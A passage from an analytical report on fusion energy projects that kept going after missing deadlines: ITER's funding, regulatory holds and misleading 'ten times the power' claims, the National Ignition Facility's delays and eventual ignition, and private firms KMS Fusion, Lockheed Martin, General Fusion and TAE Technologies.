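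A member can also stay and pay less, and several seem to be doing so. Three unions representing staff of the European Commission and Fusion for Energy wrote in August 2026 that the Council had told ITER in June to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, or 20% of its income, because several members were expected to contribute less cash between 2026 and 2028 (Renouveau & Démocratie, *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026*, 2026). ITER responded by deferring about €200 million of work on some twenty systems, most of which was not holding up the 2034 date, and by planning to cut 6–8% of staff positions. The director-general said he wanted to be able to resume the deferred work quickly. The unions doubt he can, because people with years of specialized knowledge left without handing over their work to anyone.

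The unions were fighting redundancies, so their account is partisan, but it quotes dated messages to staff in detail. The ITER Organization's public announcement of the same Council meeting, *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), has "strong project execution continues" in its title and does not mention a shortfall. Seven months earlier, the Council had praised ITER for being ahead of schedule and spending less than planned. If the unions are right, ITER is heading for a financial stall, and the problem began while the work was going unusually well.

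The treaty also has an expiry date, which may matter more than the exit terms. It runs for 35 years, to October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the machine down unless France agrees to a shorter period. The shutdown would therefore begin in October 2037, two years before ITER is due to start running on deuterium and tritium, the fuel it was built to burn. The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but every member must agree to this by October 2036, six years before the expiry. Until now, a government that had lost interest could simply let the project continue. A full ten-year extension would allow perhaps eight years of experiments with deuterium and tritium.

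### Outside reviews and the culture inside

The treaty requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor every two years to judge how well ITER is managed. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the 2013 assessment, which was scathing. His team recommended that ITER create a project culture, instil a nuclear safety culture, draw up a realistic schedule and replace its director-general sooner than planned. Bernard Bigot took over in 2015 and had a new schedule within about a year.

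In April 2016 the European Parliament's budgetary control committee voted unanimously against approving the EU's ITER accounts, citing cost overruns, delays and mismanagement, according to EU Reporter's *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project* (2016). The new schedule also turned out to be unrealistic. Bigot's successor, Pietro Barabaschi, told the Parliament in late 2023 that staff lacked motivation because of "an overoptimistic schedule and unachievable objectives". He also admitted that the project had faulty components, lacked expertise in some technical areas and had lost the trust of the French nuclear authorities.

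This was a much franker account than ITER usually gave in public. Barabaschi ordered technical reviews, reorganized the staff and brought the Domestic Agencies' teams closer to his own. He also produced the 2024 plan, which ITER has so far beaten. But two years of good results against a new plan don't prove much about the culture, because the dates that matter are in the 2030s. Barabaschi won't be there to meet them, as ITER was advertising for his replacement in November 2026.

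### The regulator's hold on assembly

The treaty gives the ITER Organization legal immunities, but it must still follow French nuclear safety law. The French regulator, ASN (ASNR since 2025), can therefore stop work at ITER, and its officials have no schedule of their own to meet. In 2013 it set a "hold point" that barred ITER from beginning to assemble the vacuum vessel until ASN agreed. ITER asked for that agreement in February 2021, and ASN refused on 25 January 2022 in a letter headed *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022).

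The main difficulty was weight. ITER expected more neutrons over the machine's life than the design limit allowed, and its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe. It might therefore need more shielding, and the shielding design was not finished. Shielding is heavy, and it all has to rest on a single concrete slab, which ASN had let ITER pour in 2014 on condition that ITER later prove the slab could carry the finished machine. ITER's calculations left out recent design changes and the fact that the slab had already lifted off some of its earthquake bearings. The first two vessel sectors were also the wrong shape at the edges, so ASN could not be sure that the planned welds would work.

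ASN concluded that the design was not settled enough to approve. It told ITER not to do anything to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse, and recommended a thorough design review with outside experts. ITER's public account was much milder. Perrier (2022), who headed ITER's safety and quality department, described ASN's letter in *Tokamak assembly hold point* as a request for "some further clarifications" and the shape errors as "limited". He was right that hold points are a normal part of licensing, and that this one had not yet delayed anything, since the second module was months from being ready.

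In May 2022 ITER lowered the first module into the pit anyway, on the grounds that only welding was irreversible. Then inspectors found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, the panels that keep heat away from the magnets. The installation could still be reversed, as ITER had argued. "We have no other solution but to remove it", Barabaschi said of the installed module in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*.

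The American Nuclear Society reported that workers had to strip all 23 kilometres of cooling pipe from the shield panels and replace it with pipe made of a more corrosion-resistant steel. Welding robots built up metal where the edges of the vessel sectors were too low, and machine tools then cut the edges to shape. In its review of 2022, ASN wrote that inspections had revealed "a lack of safety culture" in the way ITER handled some manufacturing faults, including the misshapen sectors.

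Michel Claessens, who ran ITER's communications from 2011 to 2015, accused the organization of "silencing or firing" employees who spoke openly about problems with the reactor. He made the charge in *ITER* (Claessens, 2021), a report he sent to the European Commission, the ITER Council and others, and based it on conversations with staff, including several heads of department. He was a former insider with a grievance, and his charge is hard to verify from outside. But he made it almost three months before ASN's refusal, and Barabaschi later admitted to serious management problems, though not to reprisals. The unions make a related complaint about the 2026 redundancies. They say ITER forbade the people it was dismissing to discuss their letters with most outsiders, and that the director-general's message to staff repeatedly mentioned disciplinary proceedings.

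ITER prefers to point to its accident record. The ITER Organization's *ITER Safety Day 2025* (2025) reports 20 lost-time injuries on site by that year's safety day, compared with 18 at the same point in 2024 and more in earlier years. Those numbers are respectable for a large building site, but they don't measure whether engineers report a bad weld or a missing calculation, which was ASN's concern.

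The hold remained in place after the first module was repaired. In its report on 2025, ASNR wrote that assembly of the vessel still needed its authorization and that ITER planned to apply in 2026. ITER had struggled to make a conclusive safety case for the machine's whole life, and proposed instead to make one for each phase of operation, using what it learned in the phase before. This is a sensible way to handle a machine with no precedent, though it postpones the hardest questions until after the money has been spent. ASNR's inspectors still found that ITER was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many design changes.

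In 2026 the regulator gave way on one point and exempted the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment. The American Nuclear Society's *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* explains that those rules came from fission reactors, where pressure is the main load, whereas the largest forces on ITER's vessel are electromagnetic. The engineering argument looks sound. The Council also welcomed the time and money the exemption would save.

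### Ten times the power put in

For years ITER's descriptions of its goal made the machine sound much better than it is. On an old version of its website, quoted by Krivit (2019), ITER promised 500 megawatts of output for 50 of input, "or ten times the amount of energy put in". In another version, which Rezwan copied to a fusion forum, it promised "ten times the power it consumes". But the 50 megawatts is only the heat that reaches the plasma. New Energy Times' *ITER True and False* estimates that the heating systems will need 150 megawatts of electricity to supply that heat, and that the whole site will draw about 300.

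The difference determines whether a plant like ITER would produce any net power. If it turned all 550 megawatts of fusion power and heating into electricity at 40% efficiency, it would generate 220 megawatts. That is more than the 150 megawatts the heating systems use, but the magnets, refrigeration and pumps also need power. Together they bring the plant's consumption to 300 megawatts, so it would lose 80 megawatts. Krivit, in *ITER's net loss*, gives the same figure as the best case.

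Steven Krivit, who runs the small news site New Energy Times, did more than anyone to expose the error. He had made it himself, as he told the radio station WHYY for *A fusion experiment promised to be the next step*. He believed that JET had returned 67% of the power it used until he asked its scientists about the whole machine and learned that the figure was about 1%. He published his findings on ITER in 2017. The 300-megawatt figure had appeared in a document from a German parliamentary hearing in 2001, but Krivit (2018) found only one official government website, run by a Japanese fusion group, that had explained the point clearly.

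Krivit has sometimes called the wording incompetent or dishonest. The evidence suggests incompetence more than dishonesty, at least among the press officers. In 2008 ITER trained its communications staff to "implement consistent message worldwide", which was that ten times more energy would come out than went in. According to New Energy Times' *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives*, Neil Calder, the spokesman at the time, told Krivit in 2020 that senior staff had advised him the reactor would consume 50 megawatts. Those senior staff are harder to excuse, because anyone designing the power supply knew the real number.

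ITER's wording did improve. By 2019 Krivit acknowledged that fusion scientists had been describing the project more accurately for two years. The press took longer, and New Energy Times collected more than 100 news articles with the wrong figures. Gizmodo corrected its figures in October 2021. New Energy Times (2021) reported that Laban Coblentz, then ITER's head of communications, denied any "gigantic public deception or misconception" and said ITER had contacted journalists who misunderstood the numbers. But many of those journalists had only repeated what ITER used to promise on its own website.

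## Laser fusion and the National Ignition Facility

Laser fusion grew out of hydrogen bomb design. In 1957 Harold Brown, who led the bomb designers at Livermore, asked a young physicist, John Nuckolls, whether a power plant could run on half-megaton bombs exploded in a steam-filled cavity inside a mountain. In *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*, Nuckolls (2007) recalls that the scheme seemed no cheaper than ordinary nuclear power. He began looking for a much smaller explosion that would not need an atomic bomb to set it off. In 1961 he proposed a "thermonuclear engine" to Livermore's director, in which a laser would ignite one droplet of deuterium and tritium after another, much as a car engine burns petrol.

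### How much energy the laser would need

Simply heating the fuel would take an impossibly large laser, so Nuckolls planned to compress it first. He estimated that compressing a sphere of fuel a thousandfold could cut the energy required by a factor of nearly a million.

The government declassified part of this work in the early 1970s. *Laser Implosion of DT to Densities > 1000 g/cm3* (Nuckolls, Wood and colleagues, October 1972) calculated that less than one kilojoule of laser light might release an equal amount of fusion energy. A kilojoule is about enough to warm a cup of water by one degree Celsius. The paper also calculated that a power plant would break even at a gain of 25 if the laser turned 10% of its electricity into light and the generators were 40% efficient, because 0.1 × 0.4 × 25 = 1.

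The kilojoule figure was a best case that assumed a perfectly spherical implosion and an ideal laser pulse. Nuckolls had already told government advisers that a safer design would need several megajoules, but he writes that the low figure gave "a strong impetus" to plans for a 10-kilojoule laser. Ray Kidder, who had led Livermore's first laser fusion programme, wanted to go more slowly because nobody knew how plasma would respond to such intense light. Nuckolls and his colleague Lowell Wood replied that ten years of the existing research would cost several times as much as the laser.

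Advocates of laser fusion won the argument, and federal spending on it rose more than tenfold in three years, to about $30 million a year, according to Physics Today's *Laser-induced thermonuclear fusion*. A private company, KMS Fusion, was working from a similar estimate.

Kidder's worry proved justified when Livermore fired its new laser, Shiva, in the late 1970s. The light produced fast electrons that heated the fuel too early, making it harder to compress. The plasma also reflected some of the light back out of the target. After redesigning the targets, the team compressed fuel to 100 times its liquid density, but the 1972 proposal had relied on reaching several thousand times.

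Shorter-wavelength light would reduce these problems, but the budget for the next laser, Nova, did not cover producing it. A review committee recommended paying for the change by building only ten of Nova's twenty planned beams, which left the laser with 30 kilojoules instead of 100. The committee also made ignition the programme's main goal, although ignition would probably require a laser of about a megajoule.

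| Date of estimate | Energy required | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 3 MJ | Gain of about 10 |
| 1964 | Somewhat under 1 MJ | Ignition |
| 1972 | Under 1 kJ | Breakeven |
| Late 1970s | About 1 MJ | Ignition |
| Late 1980s | 10 MJ | Ignition |
| 1992 | 1–2 MJ | Ignition |
| 2022 (achieved) | 2.05 MJ | Gain of 1.5 |

The estimate rose ten-thousandfold between 1972 and the late 1980s, then fell again as target designs improved. Nuckolls's 1960 calculation, made a month before anyone announced a working laser, was much closer to the truth than the famous 1972 estimate. Some of the evidence behind the later figures came from underground nuclear explosions that Livermore and Los Alamos used to test fuel capsules during the 1970s and 1980s. The government has never released the detailed results.

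### A laser for a country that had stopped testing bombs

Laser fusion had military funding from the start. Conn writes that the government placed it under defence programmes, where its budget grew from almost nothing to nearly $100 million a year during the 1970s. Livermore added commercial power to the programme's goals after the 1973 oil crisis, but Nuckolls says little energy funding followed.

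Nuckolls became Livermore's director in 1988, when an ignition laser looked likely to cost billions of dollars. He admits that the weapons programme would have gained more from spending that money on nuclear tests. By 1992 his staff thought they could build a smaller laser for about $1 billion. When he proposed it that May to the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, Watkins told him, "You should be ashamed!" Watkins needed the money for the rest of the weapons complex.

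Later that year Congress suspended nuclear testing. Weapons scientists could no longer explode a bomb to check that an ageing design still worked, and the directors of all three weapons laboratories asked Watkins to approve the laser as a partial substitute. He authorized the first step in January 1993, five days before leaving office, although the case for laser fusion as a source of electricity was no stronger than it had been in May.

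The laser became the National Ignition Facility (NIF), part of the stockpile stewardship programme. Its experiments would reproduce some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion so that scientists could test their computer models of weapons. According to Rowberg's *The National Ignition Facility* (2001), NIF was also meant to preserve expertise in weapons design. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) reports that the Energy Department planned to use about 85% of the experiments for weapons physics.

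The department that sponsored laser fusion had little reason to study the parts that matter only for electricity. Conn notes that it could support only defence-related work on inertial fusion, so the electricity industry's research institute paid for the first comprehensive study of a laser fusion reactor. Manheimer's *For a New Department of Energy lab to examine laser fusion for civilian energy* (2025) lists other topics that the weapons programme neglected, including efficient lasers, rapid firing and cheap targets.

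Manheimer's main example is the target. NIF's beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder called a hohlraum, usually made of gold or uranium, and the X-rays it gives off crush the fuel capsule. This suits weapons research because X-rays also drive the implosion in a hydrogen bomb. But only 10–15% of the laser's energy reaches the capsule, and every shot destroys the hohlraum, which costs thousands of dollars. He calculates that a shot releasing 100 megajoules would yield about 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth roughly a dollar.

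Manheimer is a retired Navy physicist who favours a rival method without a hohlraum, but NIF's design supports his general complaint. The 1972 proposal assumed a laser efficiency of 10%, and NIF manages about 0.7%. Nuckolls writes that a power plant would have to ignite billions of targets over thirty years. NIF had averaged about one shot a day by the end of 2012, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*

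### Overruns and bad news

When the Energy Department approved construction in 1995, it expected to finish NIF in 2002 for about $2.1 billion, including supporting research. Livermore hoped for ignition in 2003. By June 2000 the department expected to spend $3.3 billion and finish in 2008, with ignition in 2010. If the 2003 target dates from the 1995 approval, the ignition date slipped seven years over a five-year period, a slip rate of 1.4 years per year.

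GAO thought the true cost was closer to $3.9 billion. Most of the difference was the cost of designing and making targets, which the department had left out because it classed that work as weapons research. The weapons mission therefore helped pay for the laser and also lowered its reported cost.

GAO blamed poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the department. The project manager had little experience with large projects and no control over some of the research that NIF depended on. Rowberg reports that the reserve for unexpected costs had fallen from 15% of the estimate to 7.6% before the project was half complete. Assembling the laser required far cleaner conditions than Livermore had planned for, so the laboratory had to bring in outside contractors.

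Livermore's project staff recognized the problem in March 1999 but did not tell department headquarters until June, and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson learned of it only in August. GAO found that the head of the laser programme had kept assuring his superiors and Congress that NIF was on budget while his staff were briefing him on evidence that it was not. Richardson's advisers concluded that "no one gets a passing grade on NIF management", in a report quoted in FYI's *Reports Blame Mismanagement for NIF Delay and Cost Overruns* (2000).

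These audits covered money and management, so they provide no evidence about injuries at NIF. But they are relevant to whether bad news reaches the people who can act on it, which is part of safety culture. At NIF, bad news took five months to reach the Energy Secretary, and a manager who conceals a cost overrun might also conceal a hazard.

Congress told the department to produce a new plan or prepare to terminate the project. Richardson decided to cover the overrun from the existing weapons budget. Rowberg cites a second GAO report, from 2001, which found that the three weapons laboratories disagreed about NIF's value. Livermore completed the laser in 2009 at a cost of $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010). By then the budget for the experiments had grown by another $400 million, and the date for completing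 them had moved to September 2012.

### The National Ignition Campaign

The experiments were part of the National Ignition Campaign, which the Energy Department had set up in 2005. In *Initial Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, Koonin (2010), then the department's under secretary for science, called ignition a goal of "overriding importance" for the whole department.

Accounts differ on who set the deadline of 30 September 2012. *NIF responds to fusion 'deadline' expiry* (2012) attributes it to Congress and calls it arbitrary. Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* (2016) calls it self-imposed and says that NIF's leaders had guaranteed ignition in 2009. The scientific summary of the campaign, *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, describes a softer goal of demonstrating ignition by that date "if possible". It also reports that when Livermore finished the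 laser, NIF lacked almost all the instruments and equipment needed for ignition experiments. Installing and testing them took about half of the three years, which left researchers little time for the experiments.

Expectations were high nonetheless. Computer models indicated that 1.8 megajoules of laser light would ignite the fuel, and Nuckolls wrote in 2007 that NIF's targets should release 30 to 100 megajoules. The campaign ended without ignition. After a change of method, a shot in late 2013 still produced only about 14 kilojoules, roughly one two-thousandth of Nuckolls's low estimate.

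Two months before the deadline, Crandall (2012) summarized the views of outside experts in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*. They praised the laser, the instruments and the targets. The problem was the simulations, which had predicted that the existing designs would ignite or come close. By the campaign's own measure of progress, the best shots had reached 10% of the value needed for a megajoule of fusion energy.

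One error was that the models overestimated how much of the laser's energy reached the capsule. Modellers had to adjust the X-ray strength by up to 60% to match what they saw. Better data on the capsule material later cut the correction to about 20%.

The designers made a more serious error about how thin the capsule's shell could safely become. X-rays boil off the outside of the shell, and the recoil drives the rest inwards. To reach the planned speed of 370 kilometres per second, the X-rays had to boil away most of the shell, but a thin shell is more likely to break up and mix with the fuel, cooling the fuel. The designers had expected to be safe until only 0.28 milligrams of shell remained, but the fusion yield fell sharply once less than 0.40 milligrams remained, at speeds above about 300 kilometres per second. Less than a millionth of a gram of shell material in the fuel was enough to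 cause this drop.

The implosions were also lopsided, and the pressure at the centre was only a third to a half of what ignition required. According to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*, Koonin said that the best shots gave only 20% of the predicted yield, even after staff had adjusted the simulations for known problems. The researchers could not trust the models they used for planning, so it was hard to choose the next experiment.

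None of Crandall's reviewers expected ignition by the end of 2012, though several thought it possible within a few years. Another panel argued that deadlines for this kind of discovery are often unrealistic and that the government should not cut the programme for missing one, according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone*.

### Ten years after the deadline

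In the months before the deadline, NIF's managers talked more and more about energy, and Livermore was designing a power plant called LIFE (Laser Inertial Fusion Energy). After the campaign failed, *What's next for the inertial confinement fusion effort?* (Nuclear News, 2013) reported that LIFE's schedule was untenable, and Livermore later dropped the project. A National Academies committee said in 2013 that the missed deadline did not make laser fusion energy less promising in the long run, but it thought a national programme to develop it should wait for ignition.

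The laser kept running because NIF had other missions. Crandall's reviewers had recommended that, if progress stalled, NIF should move to broader research that would improve the models and serve those missions. The department also lowered its official goal for ignition. In 2016 it said it would try to determine by 2020 whether NIF could ignite at all, according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016). This was goal redefinition, since the department could meet the new goal by proving that ignition at NIF was impossible.

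Meanwhile the researchers were working out what had gone wrong. During the campaign they had placed small amounts of germanium and copper at known depths in the capsule shell. When these elements showed up in the hot fuel, the team could tell which part of the shell had mixed in, and the evidence suggested that ripples growing on the shell's outer surface had caused the mixing. Neutron detectors at different angles showed that the compressed fuel was uneven. One possible cause was the tube used to fill the capsule, which was a hundredth of a millimetre wide, so technicians learned to make tubes half that width. In 2013 the team changed the shape of the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable.

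| Shot | Fusion energy |
|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 14 kJ |
| Best of 2018 | About 50 kJ |
| Spring 2021 | About 160 kJ |
| August 2021 | 1.3 MJ |
| December 2022 | 3.15 MJ |
| February 2024 | 5.2 MJ |
| April 2025 | 8.6 MJ |

The figures for 2018 and spring 2021 are calculated from *National Ignition Facility experiment puts researchers at threshold of fusion ignition* (Hall, 2021), which gives the August shot's yield as a multiple of each. Between 2013 and 2025 the yield rose about 600-fold, while the laser energy rose about 15%. So the 1992 estimate of the laser's size was roughly right, and most of the remaining work was on the targets and the laser pulse.

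The shot on 5 December 2022 was the first to release more fusion energy than the laser delivered, producing 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy. *Observations and properties of the first laboratory fusion experiment* attributes this to extra laser energy and better control of the known causes of loss. Results still vary a great deal. In February 2025 a new capsule design produced 5 megajoules, and a retest six weeks later set the current record of 8.6. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

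### What officials announced in 2022

The December 2022 shot released energy equal to only about 1% of the 300 megajoules of electricity that NIF's lasers draw, and the 2025 record reached about 3%. Critics complained that officials had left this electricity out of their 2022 announcement and so encouraged people to think that fusion had produced net energy. Some news reports gave the same impression. heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion* described the 2022 shot as the first to release more energy than was put in, counting only the laser light as input.

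In NIF's defense, ignition was its stated scientific aim, and the laboratory had not changed the definition to suit the result. A National Academies panel on fusion targets had kept the Academies' 1997 definition of ignition as a gain above 1. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024) explicitly compares the fusion yield with the energy of the laser light and calls the result "scientific breakeven".

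This answers any charge that NIF moved its target. It is a weaker defense of the public announcement, because few people outside the field would know that "energy in" excluded more than 99% of the electricity used. Still, NIF's claim was true on its stated terms, unlike ITER's old promise to produce ten times the power it consumed.

### What succeeded

NIF is the best evidence from fusion that a project can publicly miss its deadline, carry on and then succeed. Its sponsor came to doubt that it could ever achieve ignition, but it did, ten years late. Anyone who had closed it in 2012 because they thought the physics was impossible would have been wrong.

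NIF did achieve ignition, and its use so far has been mainly military. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton 2026) reports that Livermore has used an ignition shot to help certify that a new warhead, the W87-1, would survive hostile conditions. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it ran its own ignition experiment at NIF in June 2025, also to answer questions about weapons. The power plant that Nuckolls imagined in 1961 remains far off, and there is little money for it. Manheimer learned that one federally funded group working on lasers for fusion energy had about $16 million over four years, divided among five universities.

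NIF also doesn't quite fit a strict definition of persistence, which requires most of the effort to go into the original goal. Physics Today wrote in 2016 that weapons research would at least allow "limited opportunities to continue inching toward ignition". The researchers who wanted ignition were able to persist because the weapons programme was paying for the laser anyway. Their record is therefore poor evidence about what would happen to a team whose only sponsor had lost faith.

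Even this sponsor has been late in paying for some of NIF's upkeep. In February 2026 Brunton, who directs NIF, reported that late funding for refurbishment had let damage to the optics build up. GAO had identified the glass optics nearest the target as NIF's hardest technical problem in 2000, and they are still a weak point. Brunton had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules while crews repaired the 32 worst beamlines. NIF can still achieve ignition at that energy, since a shot in October 2023 produced 2.4 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy, according to IFPiLM's *Igniting the future*.

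In April 2026 the Energy Department's weapons agency approved an upgrade to NIF, which it justified by the needs of the nuclear stockpile (NNSA, 2026). If the funding arrives, the laser should reach 2.6 megajoules in 2032 and produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of about 12. NIF would need a gain of about 430 to power itself at its present efficiency, assuming generators that turned a third of the heat into electricity. Brunton's priorities for the next decade also include preparing for a successor in the 2040s, but no power plant. The successor would release more than 200 megajoules per shot, to fill gaps in weapons research.

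## Private fusion companies that outlived their first deadlines

Most private fusion companies depend on investors rather than on a sponsor like the weapons programme that kept NIF running. When they miss a deadline, they have to persuade somebody to put in more money. Three of the four companies below managed to do that for decades. The fourth, Lockheed Martin, stopped its fusion work even though it had plenty of money.

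| Company | Early promise | Money | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMS Fusion | 1974: electricity for the grid within ten years | Private until 1974, then about $22 million of federal money by early 1978 | Made fuel targets for the government, closed in 1993 |
| TAE Technologies | Reportedly a commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020 | About $140 million by 2015 | Started side businesses, agreed to a merger |
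| General Fusion | 2015: commercial fusion in "years, not decades" | $400 million by 2026 | Built a smaller machine, cut staff, listed its shares |
| Lockheed Martin | 2014: a prototype within five years | Its own | Ended the project |

### KMS Fusion

Keeve Siegel, an entrepreneur in Ann Arbor, Michigan, set up KMS Fusion around 1970 to use the calculations of Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California. Brueckner had modelled a laser beam striking a small sphere of fusion fuel and found that the sphere would implode and give off a burst of neutrons. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), he recalls that one kilojoule of laser energy looked like enough for ignition. He hoped to have fuel burning well with five or ten kilojoules, and KMS would then start building small reactors. Burmah Oil put in money, and so many scientists wanted to join that Brueckner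 turned many away.

The parent company, KMS Industries, announced that it could make a working reactor within five years. Its shares soared, as a reporter who covered the story remembers in The New York Sun's *The Hottest Story Ever Told?*

On 1 May 1974 KMS became the first in the United States to produce fusion neutrons with a laser. It announced them in a press release on 13 May, according to Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974), a few months before Livermore announced neutrons of its own. Mehlhorn (2024) recounts in *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy* that KMS also promised electricity for the grid within ten years. Mehlhorn visited KMS in 1973, worked in laser fusion and related research for almost fifty years, and now advises two start-ups in the field.

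The neutrons proved that some of the fuel had fused, but they gave little evidence of whether the method could ever produce useful energy. KMS was using "exploding pushers", thin glass shells that the laser heated so fast that they blew apart, driving some of the glass inwards. This heats the fuel without compressing it much, and it became clear that the method would not scale up. The calculations of Brueckner, the company's chief scientist, had also assumed a perfectly symmetrical implosion, which the real shells did not produce. He later put the error in the energy estimate at a factor of a thousand. By 1974 he had concluded that the theory was missing something important, and he went back to his university. KMS was promising electricity that same year on the basis of his calculations.

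He also thought it was practically impossible to find another investor after Burmah Oil, so KMS turned to the government, which gave it a small contract in February 1975. Siegel died the next month while testifying before a congressional committee, and KMS got its first large contract in June.

Three years later, Congress's auditors reported in *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (Staats, 1978) that the company's laser had fallen far short of the power in its contract. KMS had based the contract figure on simple calculations, and better computer models from Livermore later showed that the laser could reach only about a quarter of it. Dirt on the optics reduced the power further. The company's fuel targets, however, were better than the contract required. By 1978 KMS and the Energy Department agreed that the national laboratories should try to prove that laser fusion worked, while KMS supported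 them with targets and smaller experiments.

KMS had in effect become a supplier six years before its promised date. It survived until 1993, almost two decades after making the promise, but pursued its original goal for only a few of those years. It closed when two competitors won the contract for making targets. Mehlhorn points out that it had no other distinctive product to sell.

### Lockheed Martin

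A large company can fund fusion research from its other business, but it can also easily drop it. In 2014 Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, promised a prototype compact fusion reactor within five years. Dumaine (2015), in *Why Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel, and others are betting on fusion*, counted it among the established corporations that thought small machines could beat the big government projects. No working reactor appeared by 2019, and Lockheed later ended the work.

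Lockheed's existing business never depended on fusion, so the company did not need a merger or a government rescue. That probably made the project easier to abandon than it would have been at a start-up, where giving up on fusion usually means that everyone loses their job.

### General Fusion and the first stock listing

Michel Laberge spent ten years at a Canadian company that made printing equipment before he founded General Fusion in 2002. He told investors in April 2026 that he had worked in a rented garage on an island near Vancouver, where he squeezed a small plasma hard enough to detect a few neutrons (General Fusion, 2026). "I call that my marketing neutrons", he said. They helped him win over a local venture capital firm whose partners already knew him, and he found other investors easier to get once the first had signed up.

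His method sits between magnetic and inertial confinement. A commercial machine would spin a vat of liquid metal until a cavity opened in the middle, inject plasma into the cavity, and then use pistons to push the metal inwards and compress the plasma. The liquid metal would absorb the neutrons that damage solid walls, carry away the heat and breed tritium. The machine would need neither superconducting magnets nor giant lasers, which Laberge considers hopeless for a practical power plant.

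By 2015 General Fusion had raised $94 million. Its then chief executive, Nathan Gilliland, told Dumaine that he thought about commercial fusion "in terms of years, not decades" and that it was "just a matter of engineering". In a 2020 presentation, the company said its core technologies were ready and proposed a Fusion Demonstration Plant that would combine them all. It instead built LM26, a machine half the diameter of the planned commercial one, which compresses plasma inside a lithium liner. The company assembled LM26 in December 2024 and made its first plasma in February 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Canada’s General Fusion to become publicly traded company* (2026).

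The smaller machine did not solve General Fusion's money problems. In 2025 the company laid off staff and appealed publicly for investment, according to BetaKit's *General Fusion begins trading on Nasdaq*. It then agreed to merge with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell that raises money on the stock market to buy a private business. In January 2026, BetaKit's *General Fusion to go public on Nasdaq via $1-billion USD SPAC deal* reported that the merger might bring in up to $335 million. Such deals often raise less than the headline sum because a SPAC's shareholders can ask for their money back before the merger. General Fusion had about $150 million in cash when it became the first listed company devoted solely to fusion, on 13 July 2026.

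In its listing announcement, General Fusion (2026) said it expected the money raised to pay for several technical milestones that it aims to complete in 2028. Its LM26 machine is supposed to heat plasma to 10 million degrees, then to 100 million, and finally to meet Lawson's conditions for net fusion energy in the plasma. The machine had reached 8.4 million degrees by July. In October, General Fusion (2026) announced that it had completed the first major milestone, with a result co-authored by the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

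The company hopes to have a commercial plant in Italy by 2035, twenty years after Gilliland talked of "years, not decades". Chris Gadomski, a nuclear analyst at Bloomberg New Energy Finance, told BetaKit that $150 million was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the amount needed.

General Fusion also warned that it might never earn any revenue, that the scientific assumptions behind its technology might be wrong, and that it might not commercialize the technology "on the expected timeline or at all". Lawyers insist on such language, so it is poor evidence that the managers privately doubt their dates. But General Fusion did publish these warnings in the same document as its promises, which KMS apparently did not do in its five-year announcement.

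Despite the legal warnings, some of what the company tells investors is still imprecise. Laberge said at the April meeting that a national laboratory now gets four times as much energy out of fusion as it puts in. That figure is NIF's scientific gain, which doesn't count all the energy the machine uses.

The four companies provide little evidence about safety under pressure, because none has operated a machine anywhere near the size of a power plant and their worst hazards have never arisen. General Fusion planned to run its demonstration plant on deuterium alone, which avoids handling a supply of radioactive tritium.

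### TAE Technologies and its other businesses

TAE Technologies started in California in 1998 as Tri Alpha Energy. According to secondhand accounts, its early target was a commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, but the company was secretive at first, so this date is less certain than KMS's. Dumaine reported in 2015 that it had raised $140 million from backers including Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

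TAE has since turned parts of its fusion research into two other businesses. One sells equipment that controls electric power within microseconds. TAE needed this equipment for its own experiments and now offers it to data centres, where the power demand of AI chips rises and falls suddenly. The other uses TAE's particle accelerator technology to treat cancer. Doctors give the patient a boron compound that collects in the tumour, then aim neutrons at it. The neutrons split the boron, which kills the surrounding cells.

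These businesses give TAE something to sell if fusion takes too long, which KMS did not have. They may also change the company's purpose. Trump Media & Technology Group (2026), which plans to merge with TAE, describes TAE's mission as commercializing "advanced technologies" and calls fusion its "north star". TAE still intends to build a prototype power plant called Da Vinci, so it has not quite redefined its goal. But a company could keep fusion as its stated goal for decades while most of its staff worked on power electronics.

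TAE Technologies (2025) valued its merger with Trump Media at more than $6 billion when announcing it in December 2025. Trump Media runs President Trump's social network, Truth Social, and holds large reserves of bitcoin and cash. Each side's shareholders would own about half of the combined company. Trump Media's shareholders are due to vote on 14 December 2026, according to Trump Media & Technology Group (2026), and the companies hope to close the deal by the end of the year. Their filing contains nearly the same warning as General Fusion's, that TAE may not develop a viable reactor "on its expected timeline or at all".

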